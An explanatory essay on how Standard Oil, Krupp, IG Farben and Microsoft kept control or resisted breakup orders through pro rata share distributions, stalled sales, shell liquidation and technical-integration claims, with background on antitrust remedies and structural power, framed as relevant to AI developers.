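# How powerful companies and their leaders have used control of technology to resist breakup and accountability, and what it suggests for AI developers

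## What governments can order, and how a company can resist

A company is a legal person because a government's law allows people to form one, and that government can also restrict it, split it, take it over or end it. Governments have used these powers against trading companies, telephone networks and software makers. Some owners and managers obeyed, but others kept control of what a court had told them to give up, or made enforcement so difficult that officials settled for less. Their methods are relevant to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government that comes to depend on one of those models may have trouble enforcing an order against its developer.

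### The orders

The oldest of these powers is over the charter, the document by which a state creates a corporation. A charter can have a fixed term, as it did for the East India Company, a trading company that came to rule much of India. The British Parliament renewed the company's charter for limited periods and could change the terms at each renewal. Companies today usually have no end date, but the law still allows one. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code provides that a corporation whose charter names an end date dissolves on that date, even if nobody files a certificate of dissolution.

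Taking a charter away early is harder. Section 284 of the Delaware law, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, lets the state's Attorney General ask its business court, the Court of Chancery, to revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Lawyers sometimes call this the corporate death penalty. According to H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a note in an online law casebook, courts use it rarely, and only where a company's crimes are severe and continual. But in an older case from the same note, an Illinois medical school lost its charter for selling degrees at $25 each, though the court never found that it had committed a crime. In another, Tennessee's highest court let a baseball club keep its charter even though the club kept playing on Sundays.

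In Delaware, for example, a dissolved company continues to exist for three years, or longer if a court orders it, so that it can bring and defend lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what remains to its stockholders. It may not carry on its old business. This process is called liquidation, and a court can appoint outsiders to run it. Who gets the company's factories, patents and software can matter more than the dissolution itself.

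Dissolution has a different meaning in competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. It usually means splitting a combination of companies into separate businesses that keep operating. A divestiture is an order to sell or spin off part of a company. Both are structural remedies, which change who owns what. A behavioural remedy sets rules for conduct without changing ownership, such as a ban on exclusive contracts or a duty to let rivals connect to a network. A judge may impose either kind of remedy after a trial, or the two sides may agree on one in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its order.

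Governments prosecute companies to punish them. A convicted company pays fines and may lose licences or government contracts, and its managers may go to prison if prosecutors charge them too. Prosecutors often settle for a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge but drop it later if the company meets set terms. Nationalisation keeps the business running but transfers ownership to the state, usually under a special law and with some compensation. It suits a government that needs the service and distrusts the owners, if it can find people able to run the technology.

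Governments rarely choose drastic orders such as breakups. Phillips (2019) gave the speech *We Need to Talk* as a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies. He said that under 20% of the government's single-firm monopolisation cases from 1890 to 1999 ended in substantial divestiture, or under 10% without the merger cases. He took these figures from the judge and scholar Richard Posner. They do not measure how often companies defeat a request for a breakup, because officials seldom make one. Phillips noted that when the offence is conduct, agencies and courts almost always look for a behavioural remedy.

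Phillips, a sceptic of breakups, thinks that habit is right. If the offence is conduct, the remedy should stop the conduct. A divestiture after a merger keeps competition roughly as it was, but one after a conduct case creates an untested market and may destroy real savings from having several levels of production in one firm. The usual reply is that conduct rules leave the company with the same motive and means to break them, so somebody has to keep watching. Argentina's competition authority called that watching "highly complex" in its contribution to *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* (2022), a collection of national reports to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Phillips answers that breakups need watching too, whenever the separated companies must still connect to one another and a regulator has to police the terms. Both points seem sound. How much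 supervision a remedy needs depends less on its type than on how much the separated parts, or the company's rivals, still need from the company afterwards.

### Where enforcement depends on the company

Enforcement begins with an investigation. Officials need documents, data and often a working knowledge of the product, and the company holds most of this. The law usually lets them demand records and testimony, but investigators will not ask for a log file or piece of test software they don't know exists, and an agency that obtains the source code may have nobody who can read it.

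The government then has to prove a breach, which the law may define narrowly. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law of 1890 against monopolisation, the government must show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it won or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct. Having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices are not offences in themselves. Technical skill greatly helps the company's defence. Its engineers know the product better than the government's experts do, and they can offer the court an innocent reason for a design that also shuts out rivals.

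A finding of liability establishes that a company did harm. It gives the court little information about what the market would look like without that harm, which the court needs to choose a remedy. Before any breakup for misconduct, Phillips would require the government to show that the market's structure contributed to the conduct, that a breakup would very probably improve competition by ending that conduct, and that no behavioural remedy would do as well for the same cost or less. Judges have asked for something close to this. In the Microsoft case, a US appeals court overturned a breakup order and wanted clearer evidence that the company's conduct had caused its market power.

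Officials must also decide where to divide the company. The company drew its own internal boundaries and knows which teams share tools, staff and data. Officials who choose badly may create a business that cannot survive on its own, and even careful officials sometimes fail. Phillips counted three recent merger cases in which the buyers of divested businesses went bankrupt or otherwise left the market.

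A government depends on the company's help more during compliance than at any earlier stage. The buyer of a divested unit may rely on the seller for services during the handover, and the FTC has learned to check that the seller is not withholding important information. Customers, perhaps including the government, need the service to continue throughout. According to the OECD, remedies must be timely, effective and proportionate to prevent further damage to a market. A company that obeys slowly or hands over poor data can make a remedy late or ineffective without ever refusing to comply.

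A company often appeals an order before complying with it, and asks the court to suspend the order in the meantime. Appeals can take years, and the government needs political support throughout. Elections can bring in new ministers and agency heads, who may prefer to settle, and legislatures set the agencies' budgets. The technology also changes, so by the time an order takes effect, the product it covers may no longer matter.

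### Legal defence, leverage and defiance

Much of what people call resistance is a company using its ordinary rights. A company may contest the evidence, appeal, hire lobbyists, give money to campaigns where the law permits it, and buy advertisements against a bill. These methods may work very well and may be unfair to poorer opponents, but they do not depend on what the company makes, so a shoe manufacturer can use all of them.

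Control of a technology can give a company leverage, meaning that enforcing an order against the company would hurt the government that issued it. If an army or a tax office runs on a company's product, an order that interrupts the product hurts the government too, even if the company never makes a threat. The harm is greater when no other supplier or public service could replace the product. Control of a technology also lets a company conceal disobedience by building a product that behaves one way under inspection and another way in use. This is usually illegal, and it works only while officials believe that the company is obeying.

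If a company openly defies an order, courts can fine it for contempt and, in some countries, jail the managers responsible. Under Delaware law, the company can also lose its charter. Section 323, as printed in Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023), applies when a corporation disobeys a certain kind of final court command for 30 days. Any party with an interest in the case may report the disobedience. The Attorney General must then start proceedings, and once the facts are proven the court must declare the charter forfeit. The disobedience is sufficient grounds, whereas in an ordinary revocation case the judge has to decide whether the company's abuses are bad enough.

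Penalties like these help explain why most of the well-known conflicts between governments and technology companies consist of legal defence, leverage or both. It is hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed to the outcome. Winning an appeal doesn't show that a company is above the law, and a government may settle because its case is weak. Leverage is the better explanation when officials had the legal power to act but held back because they needed something from the company.

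### Instrumental and structural power

Political scientists make a related distinction between instrumental and structural power. Instrumental power is the influence a business gets through lobbying, money and contacts. Structural power comes from a company's place in the economy, because officials hold back when they fear that acting against the company would cause economic damage.

The second idea owes most to Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who wrote of the "privileged position of business" in *Politics and Markets* (1977). According to Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom meant that business people decide matters of public importance, such as where to build and which technology to use, and that no government can be indifferent to the resulting jobs, prices and growth. Lindblom sharpened the argument in "The Market as Prison" (1982), which Farrelly (2007)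 summarises with an example in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. A government could double the minimum wage overnight, and some voters would like it to, but no party does so, because unemployment and capital flight would follow. Governments have to induce people to invest because they cannot order them to, and many reforms are punished automatically because they weaken the inducement. On this account businesses can get their way without lobbying or conspiring.

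Businesses often lose political fights, which is a problem for the theory. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist who revived the subject after the 2008 financial crisis, wrote in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) that earlier scholars had struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence on business with the "frequent losses of business in political battles". He argues that the dependence is mutual, because states need firms to invest and firms need access to markets that states regulate. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) insists that structural power does not determine the outcome in advance.

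In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke argue that structural and instrumental power can each work automatically or require deliberate use. They compare business to a poker player. Structural power is the cards in the player's hand, which someone still has to play. Instrumental power is everything else, from a good poker face to the other players' hope that the winner will one day give them a job.

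| | Works without any action by the company | The company uses it deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental power | Officials come from the industry or hope to work there | Lobbying and campaign donations |
| Structural power | Officials expect investment to fall and drop the policy | The company rejects the government's terms because it can earn enough elsewhere |

Culpepper and Reinke tested this on the 2008 bank rescues in the United States and Britain, using the banks' sources of revenue and interviews with senior policymakers. They found that healthy banks got a better deal in Britain than in the United States, the opposite of what we would expect if lobbying and donations decided the terms. The US Treasury put $125 billion into the nine largest banks, including some that did not want it, so taxpayers did not end up owning shares only in the weakest. The American banks earned too much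 of their revenue at home to defy their regulators. In Britain, one large bank that earned most of its revenue abroad refused to join the government's plan for the whole industry, and the plan failed.

That is good evidence that a company's alternatives matter, but it comes from a few countries in one crisis, and other scholars interpret that crisis differently. Woll (2016) agrees that lobbying cannot explain why rescues varied between countries, but finds that banks were strongest when they collectively did nothing and left the government to stabilise the economy. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, defends Lindblom's older view. He argues that bargaining may settle which policy a government picks from those it considers, but that structural power also prevents some policies from being considered, and researchers have great difficulty observing a policy that nobody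 proposed.

Leverage from a technology is a concentrated form of structural power. Lindblom was describing many investors who each respond to a policy, with the damage spread across an economy. A technology company may be able to do specific damage alone by stopping one service, and the government may itself be the customer. Culpepper's point about mutual dependence still applies, because the company's strength depends both on what the government would lose without the service and how soon it could replace it, and on what the company would lose if the government closed a market to it or cancelled its contracts.

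### Famous cases are a selected sample

Historians and journalists write about long and bitter fights and find little to write about when a company quietly obeys an order, so a collection of famous cases makes resistance look more common than it is. The collection can also understate how well companies resist, because officials who expect to lose, or who fear the damage, may never open an investigation. This is Kalaitzake's difficulty again, and it means a company's greatest successes may be missing from the record.

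Famous cases are good evidence of how a method of resistance works and what a government did to overcome it, but we can't tell from them how often such resistance succeeds. We can't tell from the Posner count that Phillips cited either, because it covers only lawsuits the government chose to bring and records how they ended, not what the companies did to resist.

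## Orders obeyed in form while the owners kept control

An order to break up a company changes its charters, share registers and contracts, but control depends mostly on who owns enough shares to choose the directors. If the same people still own those shares afterwards, the company has obeyed the order and its owners have lost very little. This happened twice in twenty years to Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's American refining business. After the Second World War, the Allies tried to dismantle the German steel and arms maker Krupp and the German chemical company IG Farben. Krupp's owner kept his steelworks because nobody bought them. IG Farben's shareholders received shares in healthy new companies, while its victims had to claim against one with almost no assets.

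### The Standard Oil trust and Ohio's judgment of 1892

Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 and then bought or absorbed most of their competitors. By 1882 they had interests in dozens of companies in several states and wanted to run them as one business, so they formed a trust. Forty companies remained separate on paper, but their stockholders handed their shares to nine trustees, who used the votes to choose every company's directors. In return the stockholders received trust certificates, which paid them part of the combined profits. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the agreement in detail in *The Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. The United States* (1911).

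Ohio sued Standard Oil of Ohio, which it had chartered, and on 2 March 1892 the state's highest court declared the Standard Oil trust agreement void. Nine days later the trustees dissolved the trust. In a later lawsuit, the federal government alleged that this dissolution was a sham. The trust had controlled 84 companies, and the trustees moved the stock of 64 of them into the remaining 20, most of which they or their families and associates owned. Holders of trust certificates could exchange them for shares in those 20 companies.

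Many holders never exchanged their trust certificates for shares in the twenty companies. The journalist Ida Tarbell explained why in the last chapter of her history of Standard Oil, reprinted online as The Observatory's *Chapter 18*. By 1897 it took 194½ trust shares to get one whole share in each company. Anyone who exchanged fewer got fractional shares, which paid no dividends. The old certificates still paid large dividends, even though a court had declared the certificates void. At the end of 1892 holders had yet to exchange 477,881 trust shares, nearly half the total, and the number was the same at the end of 1896.

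George Rice, an independent refiner who owned a few trust shares, suspected that the trustees did not intend to finish dissolving the trust. He took his evidence to Ohio's attorney general, Frank Monnett, who began contempt proceedings in November 1897. In the previous five years, the trustees had cancelled only one share, which belonged to Rice. In the three months after Monnett filed, they cancelled 100,583. Tarbell, who reported the quarterly totals, was a critic of Standard Oil, but she took them from the trustees' own minutes, and it is hard to see the delay as anything but deliberate.

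Monnett then asked for the Ohio company's books. Its secretary refused to produce them because they might incriminate the company and himself. Witnesses confirmed that someone had burned sixteen boxes of books from the Cleveland office, though the company's officers said these were not the ones Monnett wanted. The judges split three to three on the contempt charge. Monnett also had antitrust suits running against four Standard companies, but his term ended in January 1900 and his successor dropped them.

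By then the owners had moved the business out of Ohio's reach. After New Jersey amended its corporation law, the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey, one of the twenty companies, rewrote its charter in 1899 so that it could hold shares in other companies. It raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its new stock for the old certificates and for shares in the other nineteen. This made it a holding company, one that exists mainly to own others. Its board did what the nine trustees had done, and most of the directors were the same men. Standard's own lawyers told the Supreme Court that the change was "practically an incorporation of the entire business by the common owners".

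### The dissolution of 1911

The federal government sued Standard under the Sherman Act in 1906. A federal court in Missouri ruled for the government in November 1909 (*United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey*), and the Supreme Court upheld the decision on 15 May 1911. The Missouri judges had learned from Ohio's experience, and their decree prohibited Standard from recreating the combination through liquidating certificates, trustees or "any similar device". It also barred the New Jersey company from voting its subsidiaries' shares or taking their dividends.

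But the decree let the company distribute those shares "ratably" to its own shareholders, which means in proportion to what each already held. Lawyers usually call this a pro rata distribution. For a shareholder with 25% of the New Jersey company, it worked as follows:

1. The New Jersey company owned all of the Atlantic Refining Company and about 71% of another subsidiary, Galena-Signal Oil.
2. It handed out both blocks of shares in proportion, so the shareholder received 25% of Atlantic and just under 18% of Galena-Signal.
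3. It did the same with each of its other subsidiaries.
4. The shareholder also kept 25% of the New Jersey company itself, which continued in business without them.

According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*, the split produced 34 independent companies. Nobody had to sell anything, and the group that had controlled one company could now outvote the other shareholders in almost all 34. Tarbell had estimated that the directors owned over half of the New Jersey company's stock and that Rockefeller alone owned nearly a third.

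The courts had a precedent for accepting this in the Northern Securities case, which concerned a holding company for two competing railways. After losing, that company also distributed its railway shares pro rata. The railway investor E. H. Harriman wanted back the particular shares he had put in, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Harriman v. Northern Securities Co* (1905). Standard's lawyers could also argue that most of its subsidiaries had never had separate owners to whom a court could return them. The Supreme Court was reluctant to force a sale to strangers because it regarded protecting property as one of the Sherman Act's purposes.

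The justices were also worried about the oil supply. The Missouri court had given Standard thirty days and banned its companies from interstate trade until they had separated. The Supreme Court extended the period to at least six months and removed the ban, because stopping the trade of such large companies might seriously injure the public. Standard's importance to the oil supply thus gave it leverage without its having to threaten anyone. Justice Harlan, who agreed that Standard had broken the law, would have left the decree unchanged. He objected in particular to the majority's remark that the separated companies might lawfully make some agreements with one another, which he thought would invite them to cooperate again. The U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri (1911) entered the revised decree on 29 July.

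Investors were not alarmed by the case against Standard. The economic study *Titan Agonistes* (2004) found no statistically significant abnormal returns, meaning movements in Standard's share price that the rest of the market can't explain, around the main events of the case. The order did not make Rockefeller poorer, since his personal fortune tripled in the years after it, but we don't know that the order caused the increase. *Titan Agonistes* tested the usual explanations and found all of them deficient. *Reappraising Standard Oil*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is sceptical of antitrust law, therefore goes too far in crediting the increase to the dissolution itself.

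On the evidence of two federal investigations, Standard Oil's successors went at least twelve years after the 1911 breakup without seriously competing with one another. The Federal Trade Commission investigated gasoline prices and reported in 1917 that the Standard companies had divided the country between them and did not compete. It blamed a "community of interest", because a comparatively small group of capitalists still owned a majority of the shares in each company. In 1923, after a three-month inquiry, a Senate committee under Robert La Follette charged that the companies still divided their marketing territory on almost the same basis as before 1911, Time reported. La Follette was a well-known opponent of the trusts, so his committee's conclusion might be weak evidence on its own, but the Commission had found the same thing six years earlier.

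The Standard companies did face competition from others. Standard once had as much as 90% of American refining capacity, but according to the Cato Institute its share had already fallen below 70% by 1911 because of new oil fields and rivals such as Texaco and Gulf. The American Action Forum's *A History of Failure* and other critiques of breakups conclude that the dissolution did little for consumers. That finding is at least as good an argument against this kind of dissolution as against breakups in general, because the 1911 decree left the successor companies with the same owners.

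### Krupp's missing buyer

The Allies were stricter with Krupp, whose owner was supposed to sell. In 1948 an American military court at Nuremberg sentenced Alfried Krupp to twelve years in prison for using slave labour and plundering occupied countries, and ordered his property confiscated. According to Stars and Stripes' *Krupp's new empire*, the US High Commissioner, John McCloy, thought the punishment was out of line with what other guilty industrialists had received. McCloy released Krupp in 1951 and cancelled the confiscation.

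The Allies could no longer take Krupp's coal and steel interests, so they had to negotiate. Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, announced the result to Parliament on 4 March 1953 (Hansard, 1953). The interests would go into three new companies, and Krupp would sell his shares in them for perhaps £20 million to £25 million. He promised not to put the proceeds into German coal or steel, and never to own or acquire a controlling interest in either industry, directly or indirectly. He kept his shipyards and engineering works.

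Several members of Parliament doubted this would work. One asked what would stop Krupp from regaining influence through nominees, and another pointed out that similar restrictions on Japan's industrial families had failed completely. Lloyd replied that the West German government had agreed to enforce the undertaking by law.

Four years later, in March 1957, the German ambassador in Washington told U.S. officials that his government had no legal power to force owners to sell. He was following up a letter in which Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had asked the United States not to press for the remaining sales. According to a memorandum of the conversation by the U.S. State Department (1957), he also said that the government's lawyers thought the arrangement unconstitutional and that it did not believe it could seek a new law. He added that the French prime minister was inclined to forget about the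 whole matter and that the British had responded similarly. When asked, he said his impression was that the request had to do with that year's German elections.

Krupp had five years to sell, until early 1958. If he missed the deadline, he could apply to a Mixed Committee of experts set up under the treaty between West Germany and the Allies. He had to show that he could not, with reasonable efforts, have sold the shares on reasonable terms, in a way compatible with the German public interest and without disrupting the German capital market, as a minister explained in Hansard's *Krupp Deconcentration Agreement* (1959). A reluctant seller could easily meet this test. Krupp argued that he could find no purchasers. One member of Parliament suggested that the British government buy the holdings or help British investors to do so (Hansard, 1959).

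By December 1960, Krupp had disposed of assets worth about £12 million, according to Hansard (1960). The rest, estimated at 74% of his coal, iron and steel assets in a House of Lords question (1960), stayed in a company called Rheinhausen. The committee extended his deadline to January 1961, then to January 1962, and eventually to 31 July 1967. Hansard (1966) records that the German government had taken no action.

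The evidence is mixed on whether Krupp really lacked buyers. Edward Heath, answering for the British government in Hansard (1961), said the committee could not have granted an extension unless it was satisfied that Krupp had made reasonable efforts and received no satisfactory offer. The committee closely studied West Germany's capital market, which was small for a sale of this size. But Hansard (1961) also shows that by July of that year the Allies had completed every other measure in their programme for German coal and steel, leaving only Krupp's Rheinhausen assets.

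Krupp was also trying to expand in steel. In April 1958 a telegram to the U.S. State Department (1958) reported that he had applied to the European Coal and Steel Community for permission to acquire the steelmaker Bochumer Verein. *Konzentration bei Krupp*, a report by the German news agency VWD, identified the intended purchaser as Rheinhausen, the company whose shares he was under orders to sell. Adding another steelworks would have made Rheinhausen more expensive and harder to sell, and it is hard to reconcile with his promise not to acquire control of a steel company, even indirectly. This doesn't prove that he turned away a good offer, but it suggests that he didn't expect to leave the industry.

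Krupp gained the most from the lack of a buyer. He was in charge of the search for one, and he kept the profits and control for as long as it lasted. The Allies also avoided a quarrel with the German government, which avoided a forced sale that its lawyers thought illegal.

The Cold War made that quarrel less attractive. Britain, France and the United States wanted West Germany as an armed ally against the Soviet Union. In the mid-1950s they gave back most of its sovereignty, so they depended on Bonn to enforce their order. Eva-Maria Roelevink's *Geschichtspolitik als Unternehmenskommunikation* (2023), which draws on Krupp's archive, reports in the chapter *Retardierende Geschichte, 1943/44–1961* that two former German statesmen, Heinrich Brüning and Herbert von Dirksen, told Krupp's uncle in 1950 that the Korean War had softened opinion of German industry, especially in England. That view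 came from Krupp's own circle, and in 1957 the ambassador spoke of the constitution and the elections, not the Soviet Union. The Cold War probably explains why the Allies did not insist, but not why Bonn and Krupp resisted.

The family finally lost control because the firm ran short of money. In March 1967 the West German government agreed to guarantee 300 million marks of the firm's export finance. In return, according to Papers Past's *Six Named For Council*, Krupp had to accept a supervisory council and turn the firm into a corporation by the end of 1968. Hermann Josef Abs of Deutsche Bank, one of the firm's main lenders, headed the council. In April, according to Papers Past's *Krupp To Give Up Control*, Krupp announced that his family would give up the business and that his son had agreed to renounce his inheritance. Krupp died that summer and left the firm to a charitable foundation.

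In May 1968 a British minister told the House of Lords that these arrangements "finally render the deconcentration Order irrelevant" (Hansard, 1968). He said the committee had found every year that the order could not be fulfilled. The Allied order had failed for fourteen years to remove the family's control, but the family gave it up within months when it needed a government guarantee. The coal and steel had still not been sold, and the coal mines left the group only in 1969, when they went to a new company called Ruhrkohle, according to Thyssenkrupp's *Krupp evolution of the group structure*.

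### IG Farben's fifty-year liquidation

IG Farben had been the largest chemical company in the world. It used an estimated 350,000 forced labourers during the war, including 30,000 Auschwitz prisoners at its synthetic rubber plant there, according to the Taipei Times (2003). It also partly owned the firm that made Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers. In 1952 the Allies split it into its original parts, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. A small part, IG Farben in liquidation, remained to settle the old company's affairs.

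The shareholders did well out of the split. The Christian Science Monitor's *Germans Have Tough Time Closing I.G. Farben* reports that they exchanged their old shares for shares in the successor companies and also received shares in the liquidation. The distribution resembled Standard Oil's, but BASF, Bayer and Hoechst became large companies in their own right, and the evidence does not suggest that a small group kept running them as one. The owners did avoid paying for I.G. Farben's past, because the factories went to the successors while the claims went mainly to the shell.

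Former forced labourers got little from it. Norbert Wollheim, a survivor, sued, and his claim and international pressure led to a settlement. About 6,500 people received one-off payments of between 2,500 and 5,000 marks, according to TU Freiberg's *The Last Thing for the Victims*. The payments went to claimants from Western countries in the 1950s, while many from Eastern Europe were still waiting half a century later, as Deutsche Welle reported. In 1995, a survivors' group asked the three big successors to pay, and a BASF spokesman denied that the company was responsible, according to CBG Network's *Wartime slave workers seek cash from German firms* (1995).

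Meanwhile, investors traded the shell's liquidation certificates on the Frankfurt stock exchange. The historian Werner Abelshauser told the Taipei Times that shareholders had "a certain interest" in keeping the company alive, though he called what was left of it "peanuts". But claimants believed that a former Swiss subsidiary had left a fortune, and Expatica's *Nazi era slave workers make new demands* (2004) put the purported sum at $2.2 billion.

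The liquidators eventually set up a foundation for the victims with 500,000 marks. More than 80,000 former forced labourers were still without compensation, according to the Irish Times' *Concentration camp gas company goes bankrupt*, so the money would have come to about six marks each. The foundation was supposed to receive more later, but the liquidators filed for insolvency on 10 November 2003. A sale of the shell's real estate, its main remaining asset, had fallen through, according to Deseret News' *Nazi-linked IG Farben to file bankruptcy* (2003). Whatever remained was expected to go to its bank creditors. TU Freiberg puts the shell's remaining liquid assets at about €21,000.

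The shell did give victims somebody to sue, which they might not have had if the Allies had abolished IG Farben outright. But nobody had given it enough money to pay their claims, or a date by which it had to finish.

### What an order has to specify

An order meant to end common control has to say who may own the shares afterwards. The 1909 decree forbade many devices but not the simplest, which was for the same people to own all the companies directly. The Supreme Court was soon more careful. When the Union Pacific railway had to give up its shares in a competitor, the Southern Pacific, it proposed to pass them to its own stockholders in proportion to their holdings. The Court refused in January 1913 (decision reproduced by FindLaw), because the same stockholders would then have had great influence over both railways. A court can limit how much any one person may hold in more than one successor,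 or make large shareholders choose between them. Either rule also has to cover relatives and nominees, as the British critics of the Krupp plan saw in 1953.

An order to sell needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Krupp had a deadline, but missing it only sent the matter to a committee that could grant another year, and the lack of a satisfactory offer counted as a reason to wait. Every extension is worth money to an owner who keeps control in the meantime.

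A court can avoid this by transferring the shares at the start to an independent trustee, who votes them until the sale and can sell at the best price available, even if the owner thinks it too low. The trustee could also sell small lots to the public if no single buyer can afford the whole. But a forced sale may bring in much less than the business is worth, and a buyer chosen in a hurry may fail, as some buyers of divested businesses have. Governments also have to accept the possible loss in advance, since the Allied law on coal and steel promised dispossessed owners compensation.

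When a company owes money to people it has harmed, the order must also say which successor pays them. Otherwise the owners can leave the debts in a shell company, as IG Farben's owners did. Whoever enforces the order needs both the legal power and a reason to use it, which the West German government, by its own account, did not have with Krupp.

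## The argument that a technology cannot be separated

A software company can resist a breakup by merging two products in the code and then telling a court that separating them would break both. The government's experts, who know the product less well, then have to disprove that claim. Standard Oil and Krupp did not have this defence, because nobody doubted that their refineries and steelworks could run under different owners.

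Microsoft used this defence in the late 1990s, but the trial judge found that the company could easily have supplied Windows without its web browser. Microsoft still avoided a breakup because an appeals court threw out the order for other reasons. Google has since kept two businesses that the government wanted it to sell, and in the more recent case the judge cited the technical difficulty of a sale as one reason.

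### How Microsoft merged its browser with Windows

In the mid-1990s, Microsoft's Windows was the leading operating system for personal computers. Programmers wrote applications for it because it had the most users, and its large selection of applications attracted more buyers. Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened this advantage because programmers could build applications on Navigator's own functions. If enough applications needed only a browser, customers would care less about which operating system they used. Microsoft released a rival browser, Internet Explorer, in July 1995.

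At first Microsoft tied Internet Explorer to Windows by contract. Computer makers that wanted Windows 95 had to take the browser and could not remove it. Nothing technical prevented them from removing it, since the first version was an ordinary program that came on a separate disk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Microsoft then feared that a contract would not be enough to stop Netscape, and in versions 3 and 4 it mixed the browser's code with the operating system's. One file, for example, contained both the code that drew Internet Explorer's window frames and the code for the Start menu.

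Windows 95 users could uninstall Internet Explorer. Microsoft removed that option in Windows 98, although users could still uninstall many other features that Microsoft also described as integrated. Windows 98 sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser.

Microsoft employees discussed combining the company's browser with Windows as a way to gain browser share. Companies often have other, good reasons to combine products, and other operating systems of the time came with browsers too, but Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson quoted the employees' emails at length in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*. One employee wrote in early 1997 that gaining browser share would be very hard "on the merits of IE 4 alone" and that Microsoft should use the operating system instead. Paul Maritz, a senior executive, agreed to hold back Windows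 98 until the new browser was ready to go into it, even if computer makers missed the Christmas season.

### Felten's removal program

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. Microsoft answered that Internet Explorer was part of Windows, so it had not tied two products together. The government hired Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, to test that claim. He examined the closely guarded source code of Windows under a court order, as Deseret News' *Court's expert* (1998) reported. He received parts of the code on 9 August. By early September, Microsoft had a copy of a program he had written with two young assistants that removed web browsing from Windows 98. The program was about 600 lines long, according to Fellows, a journalist who covered the trial.

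Felten, in *Testimony of Edward W. Felten*, described three kinds of change that the program made:

1. It deleted the Internet Explorer icon, the main program file and other files and icons that let a user start the browser directly.
2. It changed settings in the Windows Registry, a database of configuration information, so that Windows would not use Internet Explorer to display certain kinds of file.
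3. It altered two shared libraries, which are files of functions that several programs use, and added a small one of its own. Windows then opened whichever browser the user had chosen.

Felten left the shared libraries mostly alone because other companies' programs relied on them. In its own handbook, Microsoft told software developers to do the same when writing an uninstaller. Felten also wrote a second program that put the browser back. He concluded that Microsoft could sell Windows without browsing and offer the browser as an add-on, and that anyone who installed both would have the equivalent of Windows 98.

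Microsoft replied that Felten had only hidden the browser. A spokesman told reporters that Felten had "removed the keys but not the car". Fellows reported that the program deleted 90 kilobytes out of 143 megabytes, less than a tenth of one per cent. Felten also could not identify which of the about 14 million lines of code in Windows were responsible for browsing. Microsoft said this was because ideas first developed for browsing were now used throughout the operating system.

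Felten accepted that some files important to browsing were still there, but said they also did other jobs and that it didn't matter whether he had hidden the code or removed it. The Register (1998), a technology news site critical of Microsoft, found the company's description partly true and asked why it was true. Windows might need the browser's functions, or Microsoft might have put browsing code into files that had no use for it. It is hard for an outsider to tell which explanation is right from the code alone, which is why the emails and the history of separate sales mattered so much.

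### Microsoft's video

On 1 February 1999 Microsoft played the court a video made to rebut Felten. Jim Allchin, the executive who had pressed for merging the browser into Windows, vouched for it as a witness. The Register's *That video* includes a transcript, in which a Microsoft marketing director runs Felten's program on a computer and still reaches the web through the Windows help system and the update feature. He turns full browsing back on by editing the Registry, which he compares to resetting a circuit breaker at home. He also shows three applications that no longer work properly, including an internet provider's sign-up software, and complains that the modified Windows has become very slow.

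The government's lawyer, David Boies, went through the video frame by frame. Felten's program changed the title at the top of the update window, but the footage that was supposed to show the slowdown had the original title. Allchin admitted that "they filmed the wrong system". He had also testified that the test machines had only Windows 98 on them, but Microsoft had installed other software and altered the settings between tests. Boies had already asked him about twenty features presented in the video as benefits of integration, and each time Allchin agreed that a customer could get the same result by adding Internet Explorer 4 to Windows 95.

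This discredited Microsoft's evidence about speed and damaged Allchin's credibility, but Felten had not closed every route to the browser. According to Tech Monitor, he returned to court with a revised program that still let Windows Update run, and Microsoft's lawyers used that feature to open Internet Explorer in front of the judge.

### The findings, the breakup order and the appeal

Jackson sided with Felten in November 1999. He found no technical justification for Microsoft's refusal to supply Windows 98 without a browser. He reasoned that code does nothing until a computer loads it into memory and executes it, so a program that prevents this has removed the function even if the code remains on the disk. Microsoft had also failed to explain how the browser's use of shared files differed from that of any other Windows application. The revised program made Windows slightly faster and cut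 its memory use by about a fifth.

Judge Jackson counted Microsoft's greater knowledge of Windows against the company. Microsoft had found ways to start the browser that Felten had missed, but Microsoft alone decided which features of Windows to document. Jackson concluded that Felten had missed them only because he lacked information, and that Microsoft could do the same job better, as Felten himself had testified.

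The government's task was fairly easy because it only had to show that separation was possible. One working prototype is strong evidence of that, especially when the company has sold the two products separately before. Felten's success doesn't mean that three people could separate any merged product in a month.

On 7 June 2000 Jackson ordered Microsoft to split in two. CNNMoney's *Judge orders Microsoft split* (2000) reported that one company would keep Windows and the other would get everything else, including Office and Internet Explorer. It would have been the largest court-ordered split since the Bell System's in 1984. Microsoft told investors that it had four months to submit a plan and had to complete the split within a year of the plan's approval. But Jackson suspended the order to split until the company had exhausted its appeals.

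The Cato Institute's *Microsoft Decision* reports that on 28 June 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, and that the conduct it condemned included mixing Microsoft's browser code with Windows code. So a product's design can itself break the law. The court was less sure about the separate charge of tying, which means making customers take one product to get another, and sent it back for a trial judge to weigh the benefits of integration against the harm.

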